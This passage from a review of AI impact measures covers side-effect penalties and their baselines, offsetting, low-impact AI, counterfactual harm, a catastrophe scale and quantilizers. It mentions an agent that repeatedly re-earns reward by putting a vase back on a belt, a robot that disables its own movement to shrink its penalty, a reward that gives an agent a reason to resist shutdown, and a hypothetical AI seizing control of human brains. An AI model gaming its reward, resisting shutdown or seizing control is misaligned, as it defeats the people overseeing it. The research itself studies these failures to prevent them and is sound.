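The simplest stepwise baseline misses any damage that an action causes later. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so there is little to penalize. When the vase eventually breaks, it would also have broken if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its latest action. The baseline therefore includes the breakage, and the agent isn't penalized for it.

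The usual solution is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what happens if the agent does nothing from some state onward. The penalty then compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. In the first, the vase travels along the belt and breaks, while in the second it stays safely on the floor.

Krakovna and colleagues add up the values along each rollout, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ for the state k steps ahead. Suppose γ is 0.9, a state is worth 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks, and the vase breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. The rollout from the baseline state is worth 1 and the rollout from the actual state is worth 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so the agent loses 0.81β when it puts the vase on the belt. An earlier version by Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at only one future time, which is easier to compute but misses anything that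 happens later.

Rollouts require a model that can predict what happens when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one.

### The red light

With rollouts, the agent is penalized for a delayed effect when it takes the action that would cause it. Preventing the effect later doesn't remove the penalty. Krakovna, writing as Vika, showed in 2020 how bad the results can be.

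An agent has to drive from A to B along a straight road. The car starts at rest and, once it has accelerated, keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts. Ahead, the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. Suppose reaching B earns 30 points, the difference between a living pedestrian and a dead one counts as a deviation of 10, β is 1, and we ignore all smaller differences.

At the start, the agent compares accelerating with a no-op. If it accelerates and then does nothing, the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian, whereas if it takes the no-op, the car stays parked and the pedestrian lives. The agent therefore loses 10 points for accelerating, whatever it does afterwards.

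At the light, a no-op means driving on, so if the agent drives on, the actual state matches the stepwise baseline and the penalty is zero. If it brakes, the pedestrian survives but would have died in the baseline, so a measure that counts changes in both directions subtracts another 10 points. Once the pedestrian has crossed, the agent can accelerate again without a penalty.

| Baseline and choice at the light | Penalty for setting off | Penalty at the light | Total with the 30 points |
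|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, drives through | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Stepwise inaction, brakes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inaction, drives through | 0 | 10 or more | 20 or less |
| Inaction, brakes | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The agent with the stepwise baseline drives through the light. Counting only lost options doesn't help much, because both choices then earn 20 points and driving through gets the car to B sooner. A smaller reward for reaching B doesn't make the car stop at the light either. If the reward is less than 10 points, the agent never leaves A. The inaction baseline always compares outcomes with a state in which the car is parked and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent brakes.

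Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments that a pedestrian's death is bad but a pigeon flying off the road is not, so a penalty has to include some information about what people value. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should distinguish the two, since a death eliminates more options than startling a pigeon does. She wanted the baseline to give the agent a reason to undo delayed effects of either kind.

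### Paying to limit one's own choices

Armstrong also thought the example showed that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up reward now to restrict what it can do later. With the numbers above, the agent at A would sacrifice up to 10 points for a device that brakes automatically at red lights, because the device removes the collision from the rollout and setting off then incurs no penalty. But if it reaches the light without the device, it chooses not to brake.

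Unlike an automatic brake, the restriction in another of Armstrong's examples serves no purpose except to lower the penalty. In a version with simple numbers, a robot has to walk eight squares east, and a red button lies three squares south of the midpoint of its route. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which is worth 1 if the robot stands on the button and loses a tenth of its value for each step needed to get there. At the start the button is seven steps away, so the goal is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48. At the midpoint it is three steps away, so the goal is worth 0.73. The robot is penalized for each change in value, which adds up to 0.25 before the midpoint and 0.25 after it, for a total penalty of 0.50.

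Now suppose the robot disables its own southward movement for the next twelve turns. The button is then at least fifteen steps away, so the goal's value falls to 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21 and the robot receives a single penalty of 0.27. After that, it can walk the whole route without further penalty. Wherever it stands on its row, it would have to wait for the twelve turns to pass before heading south, so its steps no longer affect the goal's value. The robot lowers its total penalty by 0.23 by giving up a movement it never meant to make, and the loss affects only the imagined robot that pursues the button.

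Armstrong argued that the starting-state and inaction baselines have the same problem. A designer can make the agent formally consistent by treating the lock as part of the state of the world. The penalty then depends on whether the lock is on, which is strange for a measure of side effects.

### When an agent should undo what it did

Offsetting is bad when the agent breaks a vase it has just saved, but good when it brakes for a red light after accelerating. In Krakovna's example of good offsetting, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. With the stepwise baseline, an open door becomes the default one step later, so the agent has no reason to close it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a version in which wind blows through the open door and knocks over a vase. The agent receives the penalty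 for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

The two cases differ in how the effect relates to the purpose of the task. The agent took the vase off the belt to keep it intact, but opened the door only to get to the shop. No baseline contains that information. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both effects, and the stepwise baseline encourages it to undo neither. The starting-state baseline handles both cases correctly, but it also encourages interference.

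Krakovna proposed returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the task's results. In the vase world, the agent would earn a point for every step on which the vase is intact instead of 50 points for the rescue. Since the penalty for an intact vase is about 0.05β per step, the agent would keep the vase intact as long as β is below about 20. The original reward was flawed anyway. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in the first version of this world, the agent kept putting the vase back on the conveyor belt and taking it off again to collect the reward repeatedly. She changed the layout so that the agent could not catch up with the vase a second time.

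If designers can't write such a reward, they can restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the agent would then compare the world with one where it does nothing from that moment on, in which the vase is intact. This requires rewards that are rare and come only for finishing something. It also requires rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task, or the penalty will again miss delayed effects.

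Lindner and colleagues doubt that the task reward can prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to do so may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. And an agent that earns reward for as long as the vase stays intact has a new reason to resist being switched off. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna on AXRP, added that people want a cure for cancer because of everything the cured patients will go on to do, and nobody could list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this is hard and said she had no good answer.

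Lindner and colleagues suggest an approach for tasks that have a goal state. Using a causal graph, the designer would forbid the agent to undo anything that the goal state causes and would let it undo the rest. The agent could then close the open door but couldn't break the vase, because the goal state causes the vase to stay intact. The approach requires someone to have the graph, and it doesn't cover tasks without a clear goal state.

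In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise based on time. The agent chooses a plan for a limited period and compares its results with those of doing nothing over the same period. It then has a reason to close a door it opened before the period ends, but no reason to reverse something it did years ago. Reversing old changes is dangerous because other people may have come to depend on them. If a robot built a bridge and a town has since grown around it, tearing the bridge down would have a very large effect, even though it would bring the world closer to one without the robot. The compromise still allows a robot to smash a vase it saved a minute ago, and it misses any effect that comes after the period ends.

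By 2021 Krakovna no longer favoured the stepwise baseline, but was not satisfied with the plain inaction baseline either. The longer an agent works, the more the actual world differs from one in which it never acted, and the less relevant the comparison seems. She thought there might be no elegant baseline.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless. That is plausible for a cleaning robot, but not for a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted that the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the baseline crash too. Lindner and colleagues point out that the plain inaction baseline isn't safe either if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. One could define the default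 as "follow the road" instead, but someone would have to define a suitable default for every other task too.

Rollouts have a similar weakness, because they usually assume that the agent takes one action and then does nothing from then on. Under that assumption, an agent considering a jump is penalized for a fall that would not happen, because the rollout leaves out the landing. Lindner and colleagues recommend rollouts in which the agent continues to follow its current policy.

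An inaction baseline can also reward passivity. In a chaotic environment, any movement eventually changes the weather, so every action leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. If the penalty weight β is large, the agent does nothing. If β is small enough to let it move, the penalty hardly distinguishes ordinary disturbance from real damage. A better model of the world makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more differences. Describing the world in coarser terms helps a little, but even a coarse description would include a storm on a particular day.

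Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of specific sequences of events. If the chance of a storm next month is 5% whether or not the robot moves, the two distributions are the same, even if individual storms fall on different days. In 2021, the researchers knew of no working method based on this idea.

Averaging also has a drawback, as an example from Krakovna's AXRP interview shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody walks in and eats the sushi. If the person was going to come, the agent should leave the dish alone. If nobody was coming, destroying the dish is a side effect. Judging both cases correctly requires knowing which of them would have happened, and an average over the two loses that information. In a simulation, one can replay the same random numbers with an idle agent to find out, but this is impossible in the real world. Averaging therefore works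 only for effects like the weather, where the particular course of events doesn't matter.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, also used driving as an example in the comments on an April 2020 podcast from the Future of Life Institute (2020), on which he was a guest. He and Krakovna were discussing what people mean when they say that something had an impact on them. Krakovna thought the natural comparison was with the agent doing nothing at that moment. Shah replied that under this baseline every other driver on the road falls unconscious, causing accidents and traffic jams, so other drivers have a huge impact on you all the time simply by continuing to drive. He preferred to compare what an agent does with what the affected person expected it to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while a driver who passes out has a large one.

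Krakovna suggested a baseline in which the other drivers do nothing from the start, so they never leave their garages. Shah objected that a human life in traffic has no obvious starting point, unlike a training episode. Shah also objected that if the roads are empty in the baseline, other cars would count as having an impact on you whenever they kept you from driving at 120 miles an hour.

Krakovna objected that the expectations Shah's baseline relies on are hard to obtain and may not even be well defined, since people often feel surprised by something and also feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah accepted that he couldn't turn his baseline into code. He offered it as an account of what people would call impactful and had no firm view on which baseline a penalty should use, although he thought the driving example counted against the stepwise baseline for penalties too. His baseline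 seems right for the question he was asking, but a penalty based on it would not apply to any harm that people have come to expect. An agent that broke a plate every day would soon be able to do so without penalty.

### Calibrating the penalty

Even with a good baseline, the designer still has to choose β. A common method is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so a single reduction can skip past it and cause a previously inactive agent to do damage.

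*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight while the agent is running. It also generalizes attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with any collection of scores, such as ratings from smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all raters, of the absolute difference between the rater's scores for that action and for a baseline action. The raters don't have to agree on what is good.

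The designer sets a target for how often the agent may do something undesirable. Suppose the target is 10% and the step size is 0.1. After each violation the weight rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09, and after each clean step it falls by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so the weight has no net change when one step in ten is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate is at most the target, whatever situations the agent meets, as long as the baseline action never counts as a violation.

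They tested the method on text adventure games in which human annotators had marked unethical choices. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was whichever available action had the fewest violations. In one of the games, over ten runs of 100 steps each, the results were:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
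| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates are close to the targets, and at the loosest target the agent lost no reward. But the agent lost points only for violations beyond those of the least bad action, so by definition the baseline never lost points, even where every choice was unethical. Nothing guarantees that a no-op is safe for a car on a highway. If the designer still chose it as the baseline, each accident would raise the weight and push the agent further toward doing nothing.

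## Comparing with a world without the AI system

An inaction baseline assumes an agent that is present but idle. The *no-deployment counterfactual* is the world as it would have been if nobody had deployed the agent. The two can differ a lot because people respond to a system's presence as well as to its actions. Suppose a family buys a household robot and dismisses its cleaner. If the robot stands idle, the house gets dirty, whereas without the robot the cleaner would still come. A robot that does half the cleaner's work therefore leaves the house less dirty than an idle robot would, but dirtier than it would have been if the family had never bought the robot.

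A standard Markov decision process cannot represent a world without the agent, because every change of state follows one of the agent's actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore adds a separate set of transition probabilities for when nobody deploys the agent.

### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, based a penalty on the no-deployment counterfactual. They wanted a powerful AI with a careless goal, such as "make paperclips", to make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone. Their AI maximizes

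U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the impact and μ is a weight. The task score has an upper limit and the impact does not, so a huge task score can't make up for a huge impact.

Let X be the event that the AI starts, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The designers send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and R measures how much the probable future given X differs from the probable future given ¬X. Leaving the start to chance alone helps because, if the AI stayed off only during power cuts, the baseline would include a power cut, and R would count having electricity as part of the AI's impact.

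Armstrong and Levinstein would also put the AI in a sealed box, so that people outside can't tell whether it is running. This removes the effects of the AI's mere existence, which make a world without the AI differ from one where it sits idle. Any remaining impact comes from the AI's decisions.

KL divergence can't serve as R, because the AI is certainly running given X and certainly not running given ¬X, which makes the divergence infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe each possible world by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and leave out anything tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) explains why remote variables belong on the list. Anyone would accept Venus warming by one degree in exchange for a cure for cancer, but only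 an immensely powerful AI could warm Venus, so such a warming shows that containment has failed.

One of their formulas for R takes the largest change in the probability of any combination of values. With many variables, this can miss large effects. Twenty variables that each behave like a coin toss have about a million equally likely combinations. If the AI takes complete control of one variable, half of the combinations become impossible and the others become twice as likely, so no probability changes by more than about one in a million. Adding up the absolute changes over all combinations would give 1, out of a maximum of 2. The largest single change is big only when the AI fixes nearly all the variables.

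The baseline also depends on what people would do after a failed start. Armstrong and Levinstein note that they would probably try again. Suppose they would succeed the next day with probability 0.9, and the AI is considering an action that would make some event certain. Suppose also that the event could never happen without an AI. If the restarted AI would take the same action, the event has probability 0.9 given ¬X, so the difference is 0.1 instead of 1. The penalty is 90% smaller because the baseline world usually contains an AI too. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI disregard later attempts to start it, but they don't develop the idea.

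A penalty on all impact also penalizes the impact people want. One remedy is to compare only worlds in which the task succeeded. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the designers announce its success. R compares the world where the AI ran and the announcement came with the world where the AI didn't run and the announcement still came. The announcement has a probability of 1/1,000 when the AI is off, which is small but enough for a comparison. The AI can make its owners as rich as a lucky guess would have without being penalized for it, while R still covers everything else the AI does. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *low impact* records that critics rejected most of Armstrong's preliminary suggestions, but it counts them as progress.

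### Counterfactual harm

To find out whether a system harmed someone, we need a comparison for that individual. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson use a *structural causal model* for this, which computes each variable from its direct causes and from random noise variables that represent everything else. To find a counterfactual, they work out which noise values fit what actually happened, change the action, and recompute the outcome with the same noise.

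Suppose the agent took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. Let ā be the default action, y* an outcome that might have followed it, and U the utility of the person affected. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* would have followed ā, given a, x and y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over all values of y*. Cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero harm. They go into a matching formula for benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

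Half of all patients with a hypothetical disease recover untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, who are resistant to it. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. If resistance and allergy are independent of whether a patient would recover untreated, both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%. But treatment 1 causes no deaths, whereas treatment 2 kills the allergic patients who would have recovered untreated, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of all patients.

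The definition also allows a policy as the default. Suppose doctors normally test for the allergy, then give treatment 1 to allergic patients and treatment 2 to everyone else. For every 100 patients, the expected numbers are:

| Default | Treatment 1: harmed | Treatment 1: benefited | Treatment 2: harmed | Treatment 2: benefited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| The other treatment | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
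| Test, then choose | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

Giving everyone treatment 1 saves 30 patients and harms none compared with no treatment. Compared with testing first, it harms 16 and saves none.

The default matters just as much for a single death. Suppose a patient receives no treatment and dies. If a doctor withheld treatment 1 against clinical guidelines, the natural default is treatment 1, and the expected harm is 0.6, the chance that the patient was not resistant to it. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the evaluator, who also has to choose a comparison treatment when measuring how well a drug works.

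Clinical trials alone can't supply the numbers in the table. A trial would show that 50% of untreated patients recover and that 20% die on treatment 2, but nobody can observe the same patient in both groups. The share who would recover untreated and die on treatment 2 could be anything from 0 to 20%, and only the causal model narrows it to 10%. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, find a similar limit for an AI's beliefs. Observing the AI's behaviour can narrow the estimate of how much harm it expects to cause relative to a baseline decision, but can't in general determine the exact amount.

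An agent can avoid harm by maximizing utility minus a weight λ times the harm. In one example, Alice's investment has an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone, as would happen without the assistant. The assistant adds the certain $10 if λ is above about 12 and multiplies the stake by 20 if λ is lower. An assistant that penalizes variance instead never adds the $10 and may cancel the investment, because its penalty includes market fluctuations that it didn't cause.

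Richens and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the person's utility depends enough on the outcome, then for any objective that uses only actual outcomes, some change in the environment will lead the agent to do needless harm, even if it can retrain after the change.

### A default level of well-being

*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, measures harm against a default level of well-being, or default utility, instead of a default action, partly to handle accidents. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes treatment 2, and the patient dies of the allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero, because the doctor did exactly that. If survival is the default level, the doctor harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the zero means only that an action does no harm compared with itself. Someone who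 wants to know the drug's effect should compare it with no treatment.

Measuring harm against a default level can also miss harm. In one of their counterexamples, Bob has $1, a thief steals it, and a sympathetic colleague gives him $1. Bob ends up with his default of $1, so the theft doesn't count as harm. To count it in full, the evaluator would have to set the default at $2, which is more than Bob ever had.

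The two accounts also differ on causation. Beckers and colleagues allow an evaluator to hold some facts fixed at their actual values while changing the action. Suppose an autonomous car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the cars had collided and 1 if he had not been injured, and the default utility is 1. If the evaluator holds fixed the fact that the cars did not collide, the driver would have been unhurt without the steering, so the steering harmed him. But it did not *strictly* harm him, because without it his car would in fact have hit the other car and he would have been worse off.

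Bob says he could have avoided both if the car had alerted him. The manufacturer's model has only two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing. If the model includes an alert and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. A manufacturer can therefore change the verdict by leaving options out of the model, even if everyone agrees on the default.

### Reference actions in reinforcement learning

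*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) builds a reference action into training. At each step, the agent's reward is the outcome minus β times the *harm rate*, the share of people in the same state who would have done better under the reference action.

In the simplest example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average it leaves half of the patients at each stage worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

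The harm rate depends on the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions, which trials can't measure, so Li and colleagues have to assume a value for it. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under each action, and the chosen action is better by 1 on average. The harm rate is 24% if the two outcomes are uncorrelated, 16% if the correlation is 0.5, and about 1% if it is 0.9. All three harm rates are consistent with the same data, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

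They did so on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with one of four treatment combinations as the reference. An agent trained only on outcomes had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. Adding the penalty lowered the average outcome to between 4.9 and 5.7 and the harm rate to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on β and the assumed correlation. The treatments in the records did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.38.

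A hospital that wants to know what the agent would change should compare it with those recorded treatments, since they are what patients would get without it. Comparing the agent with the fixed reference treatment doesn't measure that change, but the method can use a policy as the reference instead, so it could make the hospital's comparison too.

### Baseline value, orthogonal value and catastrophe

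A robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than they would have been without the robot, but the result is not a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues use two reference values to define a scale for how badly a system performs.

The *baseline value*, V∅, is the expected total reward, judged by human preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. People carry on as before, so it includes any progress they would have made. The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected total reward of a sequence of states that carries no information about human preferences. Many sequences fit that description, so the definition picks the one whose probabilities have the shortest program. For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

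V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

The threshold is the baseline value when η is 0 and the orthogonal value when η is 1. Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value rather than the worst possible value because the usual worry about AI is not malice. They compare that worry to people cutting down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but much better for them than deliberate torture.

All these values are averages over what the designer doesn't yet know. Even a designer who could eventually describe exactly what they want doesn't know at the start what that description will be. The performance V therefore measures how good a way of designing agents is, before anyone knows which agent will result.

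Their worked example is a 48 by 48 grid whose edges wrap around, with a "seek" square and an "avoid" square in random places. The reward is close to 1 near the seek square, close to −1 near the avoid square, and close to 0 far from both. Past human effort has brought the world's state near the seek square, and without the agent, the state moves one step closer with probability 0.8 at each time step. The discount factor is 0.9. Staying on the starting square forever would be worth about 4.1, and further human progress adds about 3.7, so the baseline value is about 7.8.

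The orthogonal value is 0. The seek and avoid squares are equally likely to be anywhere, so a square chosen without regard to them has an average reward of 0. Performance is therefore half-catastrophic if it is at most 3.9 and fully catastrophic if it is at most 0. The reward never falls below −1, so even a malicious agent couldn't score below −10.

The grid also shows how much worse an inactive agent can be than no deployment. Once the agent is deployed, its actions determine how the state changes, and one of those actions is to stay put. An agent that always stays gets 4.1, which is 47% of the way from the baseline value down to the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues interpret catastrophe as undoing the benefits of human activity, but this agent counts as nearly half-catastrophic even though it only stops further progress.

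### The Minecraft argument

A total of 0 on a grid doesn't look like a disaster, so Marklund and colleagues use an example from Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A human player has spent a long time building a city, and a designer is considering adding an AI player to help. A world of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells and 440 kinds of block can be arranged in 440 to the power of a billion ways. The formula that makes all these arrangements equally likely takes 12 symbols in Python. Nearly all of them are jumbles without a proper building, so replacing the city with one of them would be a catastrophe.

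The simplest distribution might be a different one, but its description would have to fit into 12 symbols or fewer. Describing parks and buildings almost certainly takes more than that, and so does describing something the designer detests, such as a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The orthogonal value should therefore be far below the baseline value and far above the worst case. The argument is informal and depends on the claim that nothing people want has a very short description.

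The orthogonal value also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the shortest program produces the ideal city. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect all common languages to support their conclusion. That seems right, but the orthogonal value could be bad in every common language and still be worse in some than in others. In Python, with 0 standing for an empty cell, a formula for a permanently empty world needs 8 symbols, so it is simpler than the 12-symbol formula for the jumbles. A language with a very short built-in command for picking an arrangement at random could reverse that order. Suppose the city is worth 100, a jumble 0 and an empty world 20. A performance of 55 is 45% of the way from the city to a jumble but 56% of the way from the city to an empty world, so the choice of language could determine whether it counts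 as half-catastrophic.

### When a rival would have stepped in

Suppose a city's traffic is worth 100 points a year with no automated control system and 60 with either of two companies' systems. If the city buys one system but would have bought the other if the first were unavailable, each company's counterfactual effect is zero, even though the city has lost 40 points. Each company can be right that the city would have done no better without it. AI companies reason similarly when they assess only the "marginal" risk of a new model.

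In what philosophers call preemption, one cause produces an outcome before another can. In an example that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The simple comparison shows no harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. They therefore also calculate the *direct* harm, by changing Alice's action while holding Eve's behaviour at what it actually was. Eve stole nothing, so without Alice's theft Bob would still have his clubs, and the theft counts as harm.

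However, direct harm isn't always the relevant measure. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The shot causes direct harm, but Alice fired it to prevent what Eve would have done, so the total effect matters more. In the traffic example, a city choosing between the two companies needs to know the total effect, while a regulator deciding whether to allow such systems at all needs a comparison with a world where nobody deploys one.

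Harm can also build up when no system replaces another. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that many low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch and would prefer a proof that no similar problems remain.

### When people have come to rely on the system

Withdrawing an AI system doesn't restore the world in which it was never deployed. Suppose a hospital's radiologists find 85% of tumours. The hospital deploys a system that finds 90%, and over the next ten years the radiologists leave. If the hospital switched the system off now, the remaining staff would find only 40%. The system therefore adds 5 percentage points compared with never having been deployed, but 50 compared with being withdrawn. The first comparison is the relevant one for judging whether the hospital was right to buy the system,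 and the second for deciding whether to switch it off now. An evaluator who reported only the second would be counting the 45 points lost through the radiologists' departure as part of the system's benefit.

Reliance also changes what people can reasonably expect. Beckers and colleagues compare customers who leave no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, and in a European country where nobody expects one. Only the American waiter is harmed, because the default there includes the tip. Similarly, suppose the hospital rehired its radiologists and went back to finding 85% of tumours. Patients who had come to count on 90% could say that the change harmed them, even though their care would be no worse than it was ten years earlier. In the companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the amount of harm depends on the gap between the default utility and the actual one, so the loss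 is 5 points if the default is 90% and zero if it is 85%.

### When the future without the system is bad

Marklund and colleagues' scale works only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. They expect this in any realistic case, but mention a contrived one in which the world starts near the avoid square and people keep making it worse. If the baseline value in that case is −7.8 and the orthogonal value is still 0, an agent that raises the total to −3.9 has removed half of the damage, but its performance counts as half-catastrophic on the scale. An evaluator who expects a bad future without the system can still compare results with the baseline value to see whether the system helps, but shouldn't use the scale.

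A low-impact agent has a worse problem, because its penalty makes it preserve the bad future. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, deflecting it would change almost every variable on the list, so the agent lets it hit. Armstrong and Levinstein propose using two AIs to aim a laser. One calculates the horizontal coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses for lack of a vertical coordinate, so giving the correct horizontal coordinate has little impact. The other AI does the same for the vertical coordinate. In fact both are running, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can find out that the other is on.

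Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the theory of agents, raised another objection in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can have a safe problem-solving program do the calculation, so they don't need the scheme. If the AIs must work out the physics themselves, a "correct" coordinate might achieve its goal through some unintended effect on the world.

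A designer could instead use a good future as the baseline, such as a world without cancer or terrible side effects. Armstrong points out that an agent can always reach a do-nothing baseline by doing nothing, but may be unable to reach an ideal one. It then has to choose how to fall short, and people may not like its choice. For example, it might take control of every human brain, accept a penalty on the few variables this changes, and direct everyone's behaviour so that the rest of the world matches the ideal.

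## Comparing with a reference policy

An evaluator who can't predict what the world would be like without an AI system may still know how people, or an earlier version of the system, usually act. The evaluator can use this usual behaviour, called a *reference policy*, as the baseline, and compare how likely each action is under the system and under the reference policy instead of comparing two states of the world. If the baseline is inaction, a car on a winding road crashes at the first bend. A reference policy based on how people usually drive avoids this problem. But the quality of the comparison depends on which behaviour the evaluator treats as usual.

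### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces Jessica Taylor's work on *quantilizers* with the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market. A system that simply maximizes profit would do so even if this caused a market crash. A quantilizer limits how far the system can depart from a base distribution, such as the strategies that human traders use.

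The designer ranks the strategies by proxy reward, here profit, and chooses a fraction q. The quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it imitates the most profitable tenth of what traders do. With q = 1, it imitates everything they do, and as q approaches zero, its choice approaches the most profitable strategy that any trader would use.

A strategy in the best fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and a strategy outside it becomes impossible. If D(a) is the base probability of strategy a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

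Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution, and the designer doesn't need to know what the cost is.

Suppose one in a million of the traders' strategies causes a crash that costs $10 billion, so the expected cost of a strategy drawn at random from theirs is $10,000. A quantilizer with q = 1/100 then has an expected cost of at most $1 million and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash. It reaches these limits only if every strategy that causes a crash is in the most profitable hundredth. A maximizer would be certain to cause a crash if the most profitable strategy caused one. If the designer lowers q to one in a million, the limit on the expected cost rises to $10 billion, the full cost of a crash, so the guarantee is worthless.

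The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log₂(1/q) bits, because every strategy it can pick is 1/q times as likely as under that distribution. With q = 1/1024, the divergence is 10 bits, and if there are no ties, each of these strategies also has at least 10 bits of optimization power, measured by proxy reward.

Of all the rules that guarantee expected harm of at most N times the base distribution's for every possible goal, none gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* says that only a quantilizer can give this guarantee, which is slightly too strong, since pure imitation gives it too. All the harm could come from a single action, so a rule with this guarantee can't make any action more than N times as likely as the base distribution does. To get the most proxy reward within that limit, the rule must give the actions with the highest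 proxy reward N times their base probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

An agent can approximate this by drawing 1,024 candidate actions from the base distribution and choosing the best. No action becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the same limit on harm applies. The KL divergence from the base distribution is about 8.6 bits. A language model trained only to predict text could supply the candidates if it imitates people accurately.

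### What the guarantee assumes

The limit of 1/q times the base cost is useful only if the base cost is small. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits a system's performance into the explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward for everything the designer left out. Suppose human demonstrations earn 50 points of explicit reward on average, their best tenth earns 80 and their best hundredth earns 95. Suppose also that the demonstrations lose an average of one point to things the designer left out, and that these things can only ever be bad. The guaranteed performance is then:

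| Strategy | Explicit reward | Largest implicit loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 95 | 100 | −5 |

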